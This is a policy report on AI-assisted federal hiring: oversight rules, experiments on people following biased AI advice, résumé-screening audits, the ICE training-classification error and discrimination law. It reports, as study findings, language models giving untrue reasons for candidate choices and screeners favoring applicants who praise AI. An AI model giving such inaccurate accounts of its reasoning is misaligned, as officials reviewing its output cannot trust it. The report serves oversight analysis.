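When the bias was moderate, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. The lower-paid jobs showed much the same pattern.

Doubting the AI did little to reduce its influence. For the better-paid jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favor White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

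In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says people accept an AI's biases unless the biases are obvious. Each participant saw the most biased recommendations for only one job, in which the AI picked two White candidates over two others or the reverse. A single choice like that could easily be a coincidence. An official who reviews one file at a time also cannot easily tell bias from coincidence.

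Every participant had the source documents on screen. Since the four main candidates were equally good, a participant could have justified any choice among them from the résumés alone. If the participants had been federal officials, most of their files might well have passed Kupor's test, even though the AI largely determined which group got more interviews.

The experiment probably overstates how readily an HR specialist would follow the AI. Participants could follow it without lowering the quality of their choices, they had about a minute per résumé, and nobody held them responsible for the result. Some also weren't paying much attention. In 15% of the screenings, the participant chose the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded those screenings.

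But professionals also followed a biased AI in a European experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The HR group chose between two job applicants 12 times, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen was good at an arithmetic task. About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers warned participants with the biased AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's.

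The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. An agency therefore can't treat a high number of overrides as proof that its officials are judging well. The experiment gave participants only six facts about each applicant, whereas an HR specialist would have a fuller record to check.

In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the Washington researchers argue that rules requiring a "human in the loop" don't solve this problem. Kupor also requires the human to review the record, but the Washington participants could do that too and still followed the AI.

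### When the AI's answer is wrong

An applicant either meets the minimum qualifications or doesn't, so an AI's assessment of them can be clearly wrong. Experiments in other fields have tested how often people notice such errors.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and lay people 76% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

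In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were hard to see. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. An HR specialist who checks only the passages an AI summary cites is also running a generic check.

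*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to 7% and made them more likely to override the AI. In hiring, "I can't tell from this résumé" is often the right answer, because the specialist may be able to ask for a transcript or consult an accountant. A confident AI summary could make the specialist less likely to do either.

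These findings probably apply only weakly to requirements that an official can check with simple arithmetic. If the AI undercounts an accountant's credit hours, a specialist will catch the error, but only if she adds up the hours herself. The risk is higher when a requirement needs interpretation, such as whether running a shop's payroll counts as accounting experience.

The Washington experiment is most relevant to the hiring manager's choice from a certificate. Apart from veterans' preference, no rule determines which of several good accountants the manager should pick. A manager who has read an AI's match rationales could write a sound independent conclusion in favor of any candidate.

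### Ways to make the review more independent

One remedy is to make officials commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

Reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's are still influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway toward the AI's number, whether or not this made them more accurate, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure. If HR specialists behaved the same way, one who would have given an applicant 6 points might settle on 7 after seeing an AI score of 8.

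Moving halfway to the AI's score can be reasonable, because the average of two decent estimates is often better than either one. But the final score is then partly the AI's, which fits poorly with Kupor's test.

People who feel sure of their first answer are harder to sway. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which someone's first answer to a reasoning puzzle differed from the AI's. The least confident participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%. The analysis was unplanned and covered only 27 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The pattern suggests that having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer works better for clear cases than for borderline ones, where the AI's opinion matters most.

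Judging first would still be useful to an agency because it leaves a record. If a specialist rates 30 packages before opening the AI summaries, the agency can see how many ratings change afterwards and in which direction, which is direct evidence of the AI's influence. The specialist would have to read those packages without help, so an agency trying to save time would probably do this only for a sample.

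A second remedy is to show reviewers the evidence without the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI assistance for people checking whether statements were true. Only showing the evidence and search results alone made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. The comparison covered only statements the AI was fairly unsure about, but those are also the cases where a human reviewer is most useful.

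This result supports part of OPM's approach, since tools that only highlight or quote résumé lines show evidence without a verdict. The result doesn't support tools that recommend rejecting someone or assign a score. An agency could reduce the risk by turning off the "not eligible" line at the end of a summary.

Evidence can also mislead if the AI chooses it badly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a proposal it calls Evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible outcome. For an accountant, the tool would have to look for anything that might count as auditing experience as well as for gaps. This would make two years at a family firm harder, though not impossible, to overlook.

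Agencies could also plant errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is wrong, requiring a written reason for agreeing with it as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements. It also warns against speed targets that punish people for overriding the AI, which is relevant to agencies trying to meet an 80-day hiring target.

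An agency could test its review process by putting a serious mistake into each AI summary of 20 applications from closed vacancies and counting how many its specialists catch. If they caught 12, the process would miss about 40% of mistakes like these. The test would cost little and put no applicant at risk, but nobody appears to have published one for a federal hiring tool.

### AI interviewers in a field experiment

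The best evidence for Starr's claim comes from job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the humans and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test, then decided whether to offer a job.

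The company offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants whom the AI interviewed and 8.70% of those whom humans interviewed, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026 version) reports no drop in the productivity of the workers hired, so the extra hires don't seem to have been worse employees.

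Transcripts suggest this was because the AI's interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the information that predicts job offers. When recruiters judged the AI's interviews, they relied less on the interview score and more on the language test than they did for their own interviews, so they didn't simply accept what the AI produced.

Applicants mostly didn't mind being interviewed by an AI. When the company gave them a choice, 78% chose the AI, and those who did tended to have lower test scores. In the AI group, 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the other group. But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems.

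In the experiment, human interviewers judged the people they had interviewed, while recruiters judged the AI's interviews from a recording and transcript. Some of the 12% improvement could therefore have come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which an agency could also do with two people. The higher retention makes it unlikely that recruiters were merely more generous to applicants they hadn't met.

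Jabarian also became the partner company's unpaid Chief AI Economist after the study ended. He and Henkel had registered their plan in advance, and the company had no role in the analysis, so his position there isn't a strong reason to doubt the result.

Much less of it carries over to federal hiring. The company needed a constant supply of new staff and offered a job to anyone above a quality threshold, so better interviews meant more hires. An agency with one accountant position will hire one accountant however good its interviews are, and can benefit only by picking a better one or finishing sooner. Jabarian thinks voice AI is currently best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth, his business school.

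AI interviewing may also save less time than it appears to. Applicants could book interviews faster, but recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. This is probably because people remember interviews they conducted themselves.

The experiment is most relevant to the Tech Force interviews, if the AI only collects answers and an official judges them. It provides little evidence about résumé screening, in which the AI summarizes or evaluates information the applicant has already provided.

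*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to the support Kupor describes. An AI interviewed applicants for four jobs and wrote reports on them, which only some recruiters saw. Recruiters with the reports chose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills in the AI's assessment. An employer would want this if the assessment was good, but it also means the reports had a large influence on who was chosen, often changing the result. Only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants completed the AI interview, so an agency that required one might lose many candidates before anyone could judge them.

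### How well language models read résumés

To test whether an AI screener is accurate, researchers need to know which résumés it should prefer. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 186 real job descriptions, had an AI write a résumé that met each job's requirements, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones. A good screener should always prefer the résumé with more relevant qualifications and decline to choose between two that are equally good.

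The table gives the share of pairs in which a model picked the better candidate. The first two columns average results for résumés written by two different AI models, and the last gives results for real software engineers' résumés from Reddit.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 90% |
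| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 43% |

Most of the mistakes were far less harmful than rejecting a good applicant. With the typical model, about 93% of errors were cases where it made no choice even though one candidate was better. On the real résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 92% of the time and made no choice in the other 8%. An HR office could send those undecided cases to a specialist.

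All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current models would probably score higher. The differences between models matter more to an agency. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many employers, including government agencies, use general-purpose models without adapting them to hiring. An HR office that picks a cheap model could get far worse results than one that picks a good model, and the summaries might look equally polished.

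The percentages don't translate directly into error rates for federal screening, because HR specialists compare each applicant with a fixed requirement, while the models compared two applicants with each other. But the method is well suited to testing federal screening tools. An agency could write 50 résumés that meet the requirements in its accountant job announcement, remove one required qualification from each, and check whether its tool detects the omission. The agency would know the right answers without relying on past HR decisions.

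The researchers also read some of the models' explanations. Sometimes an explanation correctly described two candidates as equally qualified but then gave an untrue reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. An official could easily catch that example by checking the résumés, but an untrue reason about job skills would be harder to notice.

Agencies have to test the model they actually use, because models differ in which groups they favor. A 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan found that models preferred White-associated names in 85% of cases, according to *BiasLab* (2026). In Castleman and colleagues' newer audit, several models favored Black and female candidates over equally qualified White men, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference. The two audits used different kinds of model, so they don't prove that the bias has reversed over time.

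Some newer biases are unrelated to race or sex. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI evaluators preferred applications from particular AI writers regardless of the candidate's quality. An accountant could get a lower score because of which chatbot wrote the cover letter. The study matched candidates to jobs artificially, and the paper also reports that differences in scores don't always change the ranking. These differences would affect a federal ranking by exact score more than a check for minimum qualifications.

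*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that AI screeners favored applicants who expressed trust in AI over others who were equally qualified. Instructing the model to act as an expert HR professional did not reliably fix this. Human reviewers would have trouble spotting the bias, because a reviewer reading one application doesn't know how the same person would have scored with different wording.

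AI screening can also produce different results when someone runs it again, and an official would find it hard to certify a score that changes by two points between runs. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) tested a system in which one AI agent represented the applicant and another the employer. Some of its selections did not recur in a second run, and different applicants passed even when overall pass rates were similar. That system is more complicated than an ordinary résumé screener, but any agency can run its own tool twice on the same applications and count the changes.

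### Human screeners make mistakes too

Agencies have to compare AI with human specialists, who can be biased themselves. In an American experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers matching résumés under different names, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Participants in the Washington experiment showed no such preference without AI, but they were choosing among hypothetical candidates.

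The most direct comparison of recruiters and AI is *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), for which Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same recorded interviews, and a year later the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores generally predicted who had a job, and how senior it was, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores or measures from the applicants' résumés.

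The recruiters' scores changed with the time of day. Their opinion of an applicant's first answer influenced their scores for later answers, and they gave too many applicants similar scores. These problems were smaller or absent in the AI's scores. The AI also gave higher scores to women and to underrepresented racial minorities than the recruiters did, so the share of women on a shortlist based on its scores would have been over 10 percentage points higher.

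This is good evidence for structured AI scoring, with a few reservations. A successful career elsewhere isn't the same as good performance in the advertised job, and the tool was a specialized product, so the result may not hold for a general chatbot. Asking applicants to record answers with no interviewer present also reduced the number who continued by about 53%, and many of the best qualified dropped out. A live online interview reduced the number by only about 20%. An agency looking for scarce technologists could lose more from these dropouts than it gains from better scores.

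The experiment is also a problem for Starr because it compared AI with humans, not AI alone with AI plus humans. If the AI's scores are better, an official who changes them may make the results worse. If the AI is biased, as in the Washington experiment, officials may adopt its bias and do worse than they would have alone. Combining AI with human judgment improves on using either alone only when each corrects more of the other's mistakes than it adds.

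The evidence therefore supports Starr's claim well when AI conducts structured interviews and people make the decisions. The claim is plausible but unproven for résumé screening, a much more obvious use for most agencies. A good model can find relevant experience that a tired specialist misses, but the available audits test models on their own. No published field experiment appears to show that federal specialists choose better employees with AI than without it.

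### The ICE résumé tool

The only publicly documented failure of AI résumé screening in federal hiring appears to be at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In autumn 2025, the agency was trying to add 10,000 officers by the end of the year and offering $50,000 signing bonuses. NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026) is based on accounts from two anonymous law enforcement officials who knew about the error.

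According to the officials, ICE used an AI tool to find applicants with law enforcement experience. Recruits with that experience took a four-week online course. Everyone else was supposed to take an eight-week in-person course at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center in Georgia, which included immigration law, gun handling and fitness tests.

The tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. It classified most new applicants as experienced, the officials said, although many had never worked for a police force or federal law enforcement agency. As a result, many recruits went to field offices without the proper training.

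ICE identified the mistake in mid-fall, more than a month into the recruitment drive. NBC News does not report who noticed it or how. The agency then started reviewing new hires' résumés by hand and brought misclassified recruits back for more training. One of the officials said ICE had therefore reached its target of 10,000 only on paper.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, called the error a "technological snag" that it had fixed quickly. A spokesperson said it affected about 200 hires, who then reported to the training center for the full course, and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without appropriate training. The two officials didn't know how many recruits had been affected, according to Gizmodo's *AI tool reportedly sent ICE recruits into the field without proper training*. They also told NBC News that field offices provide further training before officers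 go out, and that the misclassified recruits most likely received it. The department confirmed the error, but only the officials described how the tool worked.

The officials described the tool as the initial means of sorting résumés and mentioned no human check at that stage, so the experiments on biased recommendations don't explain this failure. If there was none, the tool's output was a "principal basis" for choosing each recruit's training, however that phrase is read. The choice also affected public safety, so the use was probably high-impact under M-25-21, unless the tool was a simple keyword search and didn't count as AI.

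Reading the flagged résumés would have exposed the error. A bank compliance officer's résumé lists a bank as the employer, and someone who hopes to join ICE usually describes that as a future goal. A reviewer would need perhaps a minute to see that neither person had been a police officer. A small sample would probably have been enough. Even if only one flag in ten was wrong, a random sample of 20 flagged résumés would have had an 88% chance of including at least one mistake.

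Sampling could have caught ICE's error only if the sample included people the tool had classified favorably. Kupor's sampling condition emphasizes decisions that remove an applicant, but ICE's tool removed nobody and instead gave unqualified people a shorter route into the job.

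## What duties remain when a use is not high-impact

Once an agency determines that a hiring tool is not high-impact, it can skip the seven minimum practices. Kupor writes that such a determination "changes nothing else". Agencies still have to follow civil service, disability, privacy and discrimination law, which covers some of the same ground:

| Minimum practice | What still applies to an exempt tool | Overlap |
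|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Accuracy sampling for screening tools, and checks on veterans' preference and accessibility | Partial |
| AI impact assessment | A privacy impact assessment | Partial |
| Ongoing monitoring | Periodic repeats of the same checks, and yearly audits of delegated hiring | Partial |
| Training in the specific tool | Only the general AI training that M-25-21 encourages | Gap |
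| Human oversight | The official's own review of each application | Full |
| Human review and appeal | Agency reconsideration, veterans' redress and discrimination complaints | Partial |
| Feedback from users and the public | No equivalent rule | Gap |

Human oversight may be stricter for an exempt tool than for a high-impact one. The exemption depends on an official reviewing every application, while an agency with a high-impact tool could let the software sort applicants under staff supervision.

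The most important requirement lost is probably the AI impact assessment. A privacy impact assessment covers what personal data a system collects and who can see it, but not how many good accountants a résumé screener will miss, and no one outside the development team has to check the tool for problems. The training gap also matters, because the exemption relies on HR specialists to catch the tool's mistakes, and they may never learn which résumés it tends to misread.

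### Five things to verify

Kupor tells agencies to verify five things before they deploy AI and periodically afterwards: veterans' preference, accessibility, privacy, auditable records and a way to seek reconsideration. He says they "must" do this, but also that his memo imposes nothing stricter than M-25-21, which has no such list. The underlying laws bind agencies anyway. It is less clear whether an agency breaks any rule if it doesn't check in advance, although OPM could raise the matter when it reviews the agency's delegated hiring.

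The five checks do not cover general accuracy or discrimination by race, sex or age. A tool that overlooked a third of the qualified accountants could pass all of them.

**Veterans' preference** adds 5 points to a passing score for most eligible veterans and 10 for disabled veterans. FEDweek explains that under the Rule of Many, a veteran then has priority over non-veterans with the same or a lower score, unless the agency meets the requirements for passing the veteran over. For example, a veteran who scores 86 and gets 5 points goes ahead of a non-veteran with 91.

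Under category rating, veterans with a compensable disability of at least 10% go into the top category for most jobs, but not for professional and scientific jobs at grade 9 or above on the main federal pay scale. Accounting counts as professional, so a tool must treat the same disabled veteran differently for accounting jobs at grades 7 and 9. An agency could test the tool with 20 invented applicants whose correct order it already knows, but it would be wiser to use ordinary software that follows fixed rules for this step.

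The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars federal agencies from discriminating against applicants with disabilities. Agencies must make reasonable accommodations unless that would cause undue hardship, and they must make their technology accessible. If an AI interviewer moves on after three seconds of silence, an applicant who stammers may need more time or a human interviewer.

The Act also restricts selection criteria that screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. Résumé-screening software might lower an accountant's score for a two-year gap when she was having cancer treatment. She is unlikely to ask for an accommodation because she doesn't know that software is scoring the gap, so the agency has to find the problem itself.

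**Privacy.** Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency must tell the public what kinds of records it keeps on people and limit who can see them. Any record it uses to make a decision about someone must be accurate and complete enough to be fair to that person. People can ask to see their records and request corrections. Kupor adds that agencies may process applicant data only in tools they have authorized, so an HR specialist shouldn't paste a résumé into a personal chatbot account.

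Kupor wants each hiring action to remain documented and auditable, but doesn't list which records agencies should keep. For an AI-assisted rejection, a useful file would contain the AI's output, the version of the tool and the official's reasons. If the agency saves only the reasons and the vendor later updates the model, an auditor can't find out what the official saw.

Applicants must still be able to seek reconsideration of "adverse eligibility determinations". According to a footnote, this creates no new process or right. It only requires that AI not interfere with existing ones, such as an agency's own correction procedures and the redress process for veterans in 5 U.S.C. 3330a.

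Under that statute, a veteran who believes an agency violated her preference rights has 60 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which investigates and tries to resolve the complaint. If the department hasn't resolved it after 60 days, she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employment appeals.

Four new regulations move several kinds of appeal from the Board to OPM, according to *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026). One of them covers suitability appeals, including those by applicants, so an accountant whom OPM finds unsuitable for lying about her military service would have to appeal to OPM. The redress process for veterans is safer, because Congress set the Board's role by statute and OPM can't remove it by regulation.

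### Job analysis and validation

Kupor also reminds agencies that AI-assisted steps remain subject to 5 CFR 300.103, which governs "employment practices" such as tests, qualification standards and other ways of measuring candidates. An agency must base each practice on the job analysis and show that it was professionally developed and has a rational relationship to performance in the job. The practice must not discriminate on prohibited grounds.

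An AI tool that scores candidates for an accounting job is clearly measuring them, so the agency should be able to explain why the factors that raise a score matter in accounting. A tool that only highlights résumé lines measures very little, so the regulation mostly applies to the requirements that HR compares the résumé with.

The regulation used to refer to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the most specific federal account of what validation involves. OPM removed those references on 31 July 2026, four weeks before Kupor's memo, but kept the requirements for job analysis, professional development and job-relatedness. Kupor therefore relies heavily on "validation" when the regulation no longer refers to a detailed method for it.

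### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978. Under them, a selection procedure that has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The usual test for adverse impact is the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group.

Suppose 180 men and 120 women apply for an accountant job, and an AI screener passes 90 of the men (50%) and 42 of the women (35%). The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% threshold, so the screener appears to have an adverse impact. It would have had to pass 48 women to reach the threshold. If the screener treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

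The four-fifths rule is less informative with small numbers. If a certificate lists seven men and five women and the manager interviews three men and one woman, the women's rate is only 47% of the men's. But someone choosing four names at random would pick one woman or none 42% of the time. The rule can also miss a large harm. With 5,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% for men and 42% for women, the ratio is 84%, above the 80% threshold, although 400 fewer women get through. To allow for both problems, the Guidelines also include statistical and practical significance in the assessment.

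An employer that finds an adverse impact can stop using the procedure or validate it. To validate a test for the accountant job, the employer could show that the test resembles important parts of the work, such as reconciling accounts, that people with higher scores later do the job better, or that the test measures a trait the job requires.

### Whether the Guidelines still stand

President Trump issued an executive order in April 2025 rejecting disparate-impact liability, which is liability for practices that harm one group more than another, without proof of intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, then stopped investigating complaints based on it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

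The Justice Department went further in June 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues against the Guidelines under both the Constitution and Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. To show how fear of liability can lead employers to make decisions by race, it describes the pressure on New Haven's fire department to throw out a promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better. It also objects to the paperwork, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" items for documenting a validation study.

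The Office of Legal Counsel considers unequal results relevant only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related and says that only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability. In its view, the person suing must identify the practice that caused the unequal results and an equally effective alternative that would make them less unequal.

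This approach fits AI badly because a language model can learn to favor one group without anyone at the agency intending it, so a search for intent may find nothing. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, raised a related concern about "inherent biases" in AI hiring tools. The Office of Legal Counsel could answer that the most absurd AI errors remain unlawful. For example, a screener's preference for cover letters written by a particular chatbot has no plausible connection with accounting. But an applicant would still have to discover the preference and prove its effect.

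The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts. Title VII still contains disparate-impact liability, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as the attorney Christopher Patrick told SHRM, a human resources association. If a plaintiff shows that a practice caused an unequal impact, the employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

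The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, and a separate proposal for the recordkeeping rules, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the Guidelines probably remain in the EEOC's regulations. Their status there makes little practical difference to federal hiring because OPM has already removed them from its own regulations.

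### Finding bias without demographic data

An agency can calculate a selection rate for women only if it knows which applicants are women. USAJOBS still collects this information, but OPM restricts who sees it. The Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 told agencies not to use statistics on race, sex, ethnicity or national origin in hiring decisions, or in designing or implementing assessments. In a follow-up note, OPM said it would withhold applicants' demographic data from agencies unless they had a "justified use case".

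OPM still uses the data for reports required by statute and acknowledges that they are critical for investigations and lawsuits. The note doesn't mention testing an AI tool for bias. An agency could argue that such testing is a justified use of the data, particularly since Kupor lists adverse impact among the things AI may look for in completed hires. But if the analysis showed that an AI assessment was passing too few women, the ban on using such statistics to design assessments could make it hard for the agency to act on the finding.

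Agencies can do some testing without real applicants' data. For example, they can submit the same résumé under different names, as researchers have done, and see if the result changes. This detects a tool that reacts to the name itself, which arguably amounts to unequal treatment even under the Justice Department's view. It won't detect a tool that marks down résumés for career gaps, which may be more common among women, because changing the name leaves the gap in place. The agency would have to suspect that problem first and create résumés to test for it.

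### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose an accounting job requires 24 credit hours in accounting and an applicant has 24. The AI summary lists only 21 because the AI doesn't classify a course called "Cost Systems" as accounting, and the HR specialist makes the same mistake. The applicant receives a brief notice that she doesn't meet the minimum qualifications.

No rule requires the agency to tell an applicant that it used AI, even if the tool is high-impact. The agency's public inventory might list a résumé screener, but not whether HR used it on her application. Few applicants would think to request their records under the Privacy Act, but one who did might receive any AI summary that the agency saved under her name and didn't withhold as examination material.

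Her options depend partly on the classification:

| What she might do | High-impact tool | Exempt tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for human review and appeal under M-25-21 | Yes, when appropriate | No |
| Ask HR to reconsider her qualifications | Yes | Yes, under existing procedures |
| Contest a low AI score | Yes, when appropriate | Only if existing procedures allow it |
| Use the redress process for veterans | Only for preference rights | Only for preference rights |
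| File a discrimination complaint | Yes | Yes |
| Sue because the agency ignored M-25-21 or the OPM memo | No | No |

The classification may make little difference to this applicant, because she can send HR the course description and ask for a recount, and a sensible specialist would correct the mistake. Timing matters more, because M-25-21 calls for a "timely" review of high-impact decisions, while Kupor sets no deadline for reconsideration.

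An applicant loses more if she is qualified but the AI scores her at 84 and the cutoff is 85. Kupor's item on reconsideration covers only eligibility decisions, so she can't use it to challenge her score. If the tool were high-impact, M-25-21 would give her a chance to appeal "any negative impacts", when appropriate.

An applicant who suspects discrimination generally has to contact the agency's equal employment counselor within 45 days of the alleged discrimination before she can file a complaint. Investigators can then obtain the workforce data that OPM otherwise withholds. But she can rarely tell from one rejection that a tool is biased, and she may not know that a tool was used.

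The EEOC proposed major changes to this process on 26 August 2026, the day before Kupor's memo. Applicants could skip the counseling and file directly with the agency, making it easier to start a case, but they would lose the automatic option of a hearing before an administrative judge. The proposal would also raise pleading standards and abolish administrative class complaints, according to Maatman, Coyle and Underwood (2026) in *EEOC Finalizes Strategic Plan And Proposes Overhaul Of Federal Sector Complaint Process*.

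The last two changes would make AI bias harder to challenge, because an applicant can't plead many details about software she has never seen, and the harm from a biased screener is spread across hundreds of applications. The proposal would still let the EEOC handle related individual complaints together, and applicants could still bring class actions in court. The public had 30 days to comment on the 130-page plan (Wagner, 2026, *EEOC votes to propose new rule stripping feds of hearing rights*).

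### Does a determination change nothing else?

Kupor is right that a determination doesn't exempt an agency from any other law. His conditions could even leave some applicants better off. An applicant benefits more if an official actually reads her whole application before rejecting her than if she has a right to an appeal she doesn't know she can request.

The other laws still apply, but without the minimum practices it is harder to find out whether an agency is complying with them. An applicant's lawyer could use test results, impact assessments and monitoring data to show that a screener disadvantages older accountants, and an agency could use them to see that it is about to break the Rehabilitation Act. For an exempt tool, there may be only a short determination and some accuracy samples.

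The applicant is worst off if the agency wrongly determines that a tool is not high-impact. If officials approve the AI's rejections without reading the applications, she gets neither the careful review that justified the exemption nor the appeal she would have if the tool were classified as high-impact. Agencies could reduce this risk by adding two sentences to their rejection notices, telling applicants that software helped review their application and whom to contact if they think the agency missed something.

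## How agencies have classified their AI and who checks

Before Kupor told agencies how he interprets the phrase "principal basis," they were already exempting AI tools on the ground that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Their annual public AI use inventories show how often they did this and sometimes why.

In April 2026, OMB combined agencies' 2025 inventories into one file of 3,611 AI uses. Agencies labeled 445 of them (12%) high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies put another 110, about a quarter as many, in a new category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has determined are not.

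Fewer than a third of the 3,611 uses were in full operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 in development or acquisition and 314 retired. OMB's file does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

Estimates of the growth in reported AI uses from 2024 to 2025 differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 105%, measured from the 1,757 uses in a December 2024 version of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). OMB was still updating that file in late January 2025. Figures in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) imply a later total of about 2,130, which puts growth at 69%. Some of that growth comes only from better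 reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%.

### Large differences between agencies

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
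| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Agencies do different work, so their shares should differ. Veterans Affairs treats patients and Justice investigates people, while NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is harder to explain. OMB's definition covers effects on human health, so HHS has "a category in high-impact built for them", as Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings put it in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

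One HHS tool shows how a use can leave the stricter category. When Customs and Border Protection (CBP) separates a child from a parent, it must send facts about the parent to HHS's Office of Refugee Resettlement. The facts arrive as a block of text that sometimes lacks required information. A Palantir system called ACF Horizons extracts them, makes them searchable and helps staff find what is missing.

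In 2024, HHS classified this use as "safety-impacting", one of the two categories in the old rules. In the 2025 inventory, HHS said the use was presumed high-impact but that it had determined otherwise, because the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions with serious effects. The 2024 definition also used the phrase "a principal basis", so the new rules don't obviously explain the new label.

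Anex-Ries, the Center for Democracy & Technology analyst who later criticized the OPM memo, questioned whether HHS's reading of the definition was "faithful" or "opportunistic". He noted that the justification was only two sentences long.

Those two sentences don't settle the question. Kupor would usually exempt a tool that extracts facts, but only if officials go back to the source document before deciding anything. If staff search the extracted data for a child's father and stop when they find nothing, a name the tool missed could delay finding him. HHS described what the software does but not how staff use the results, and it did not answer FedScoop's questions.

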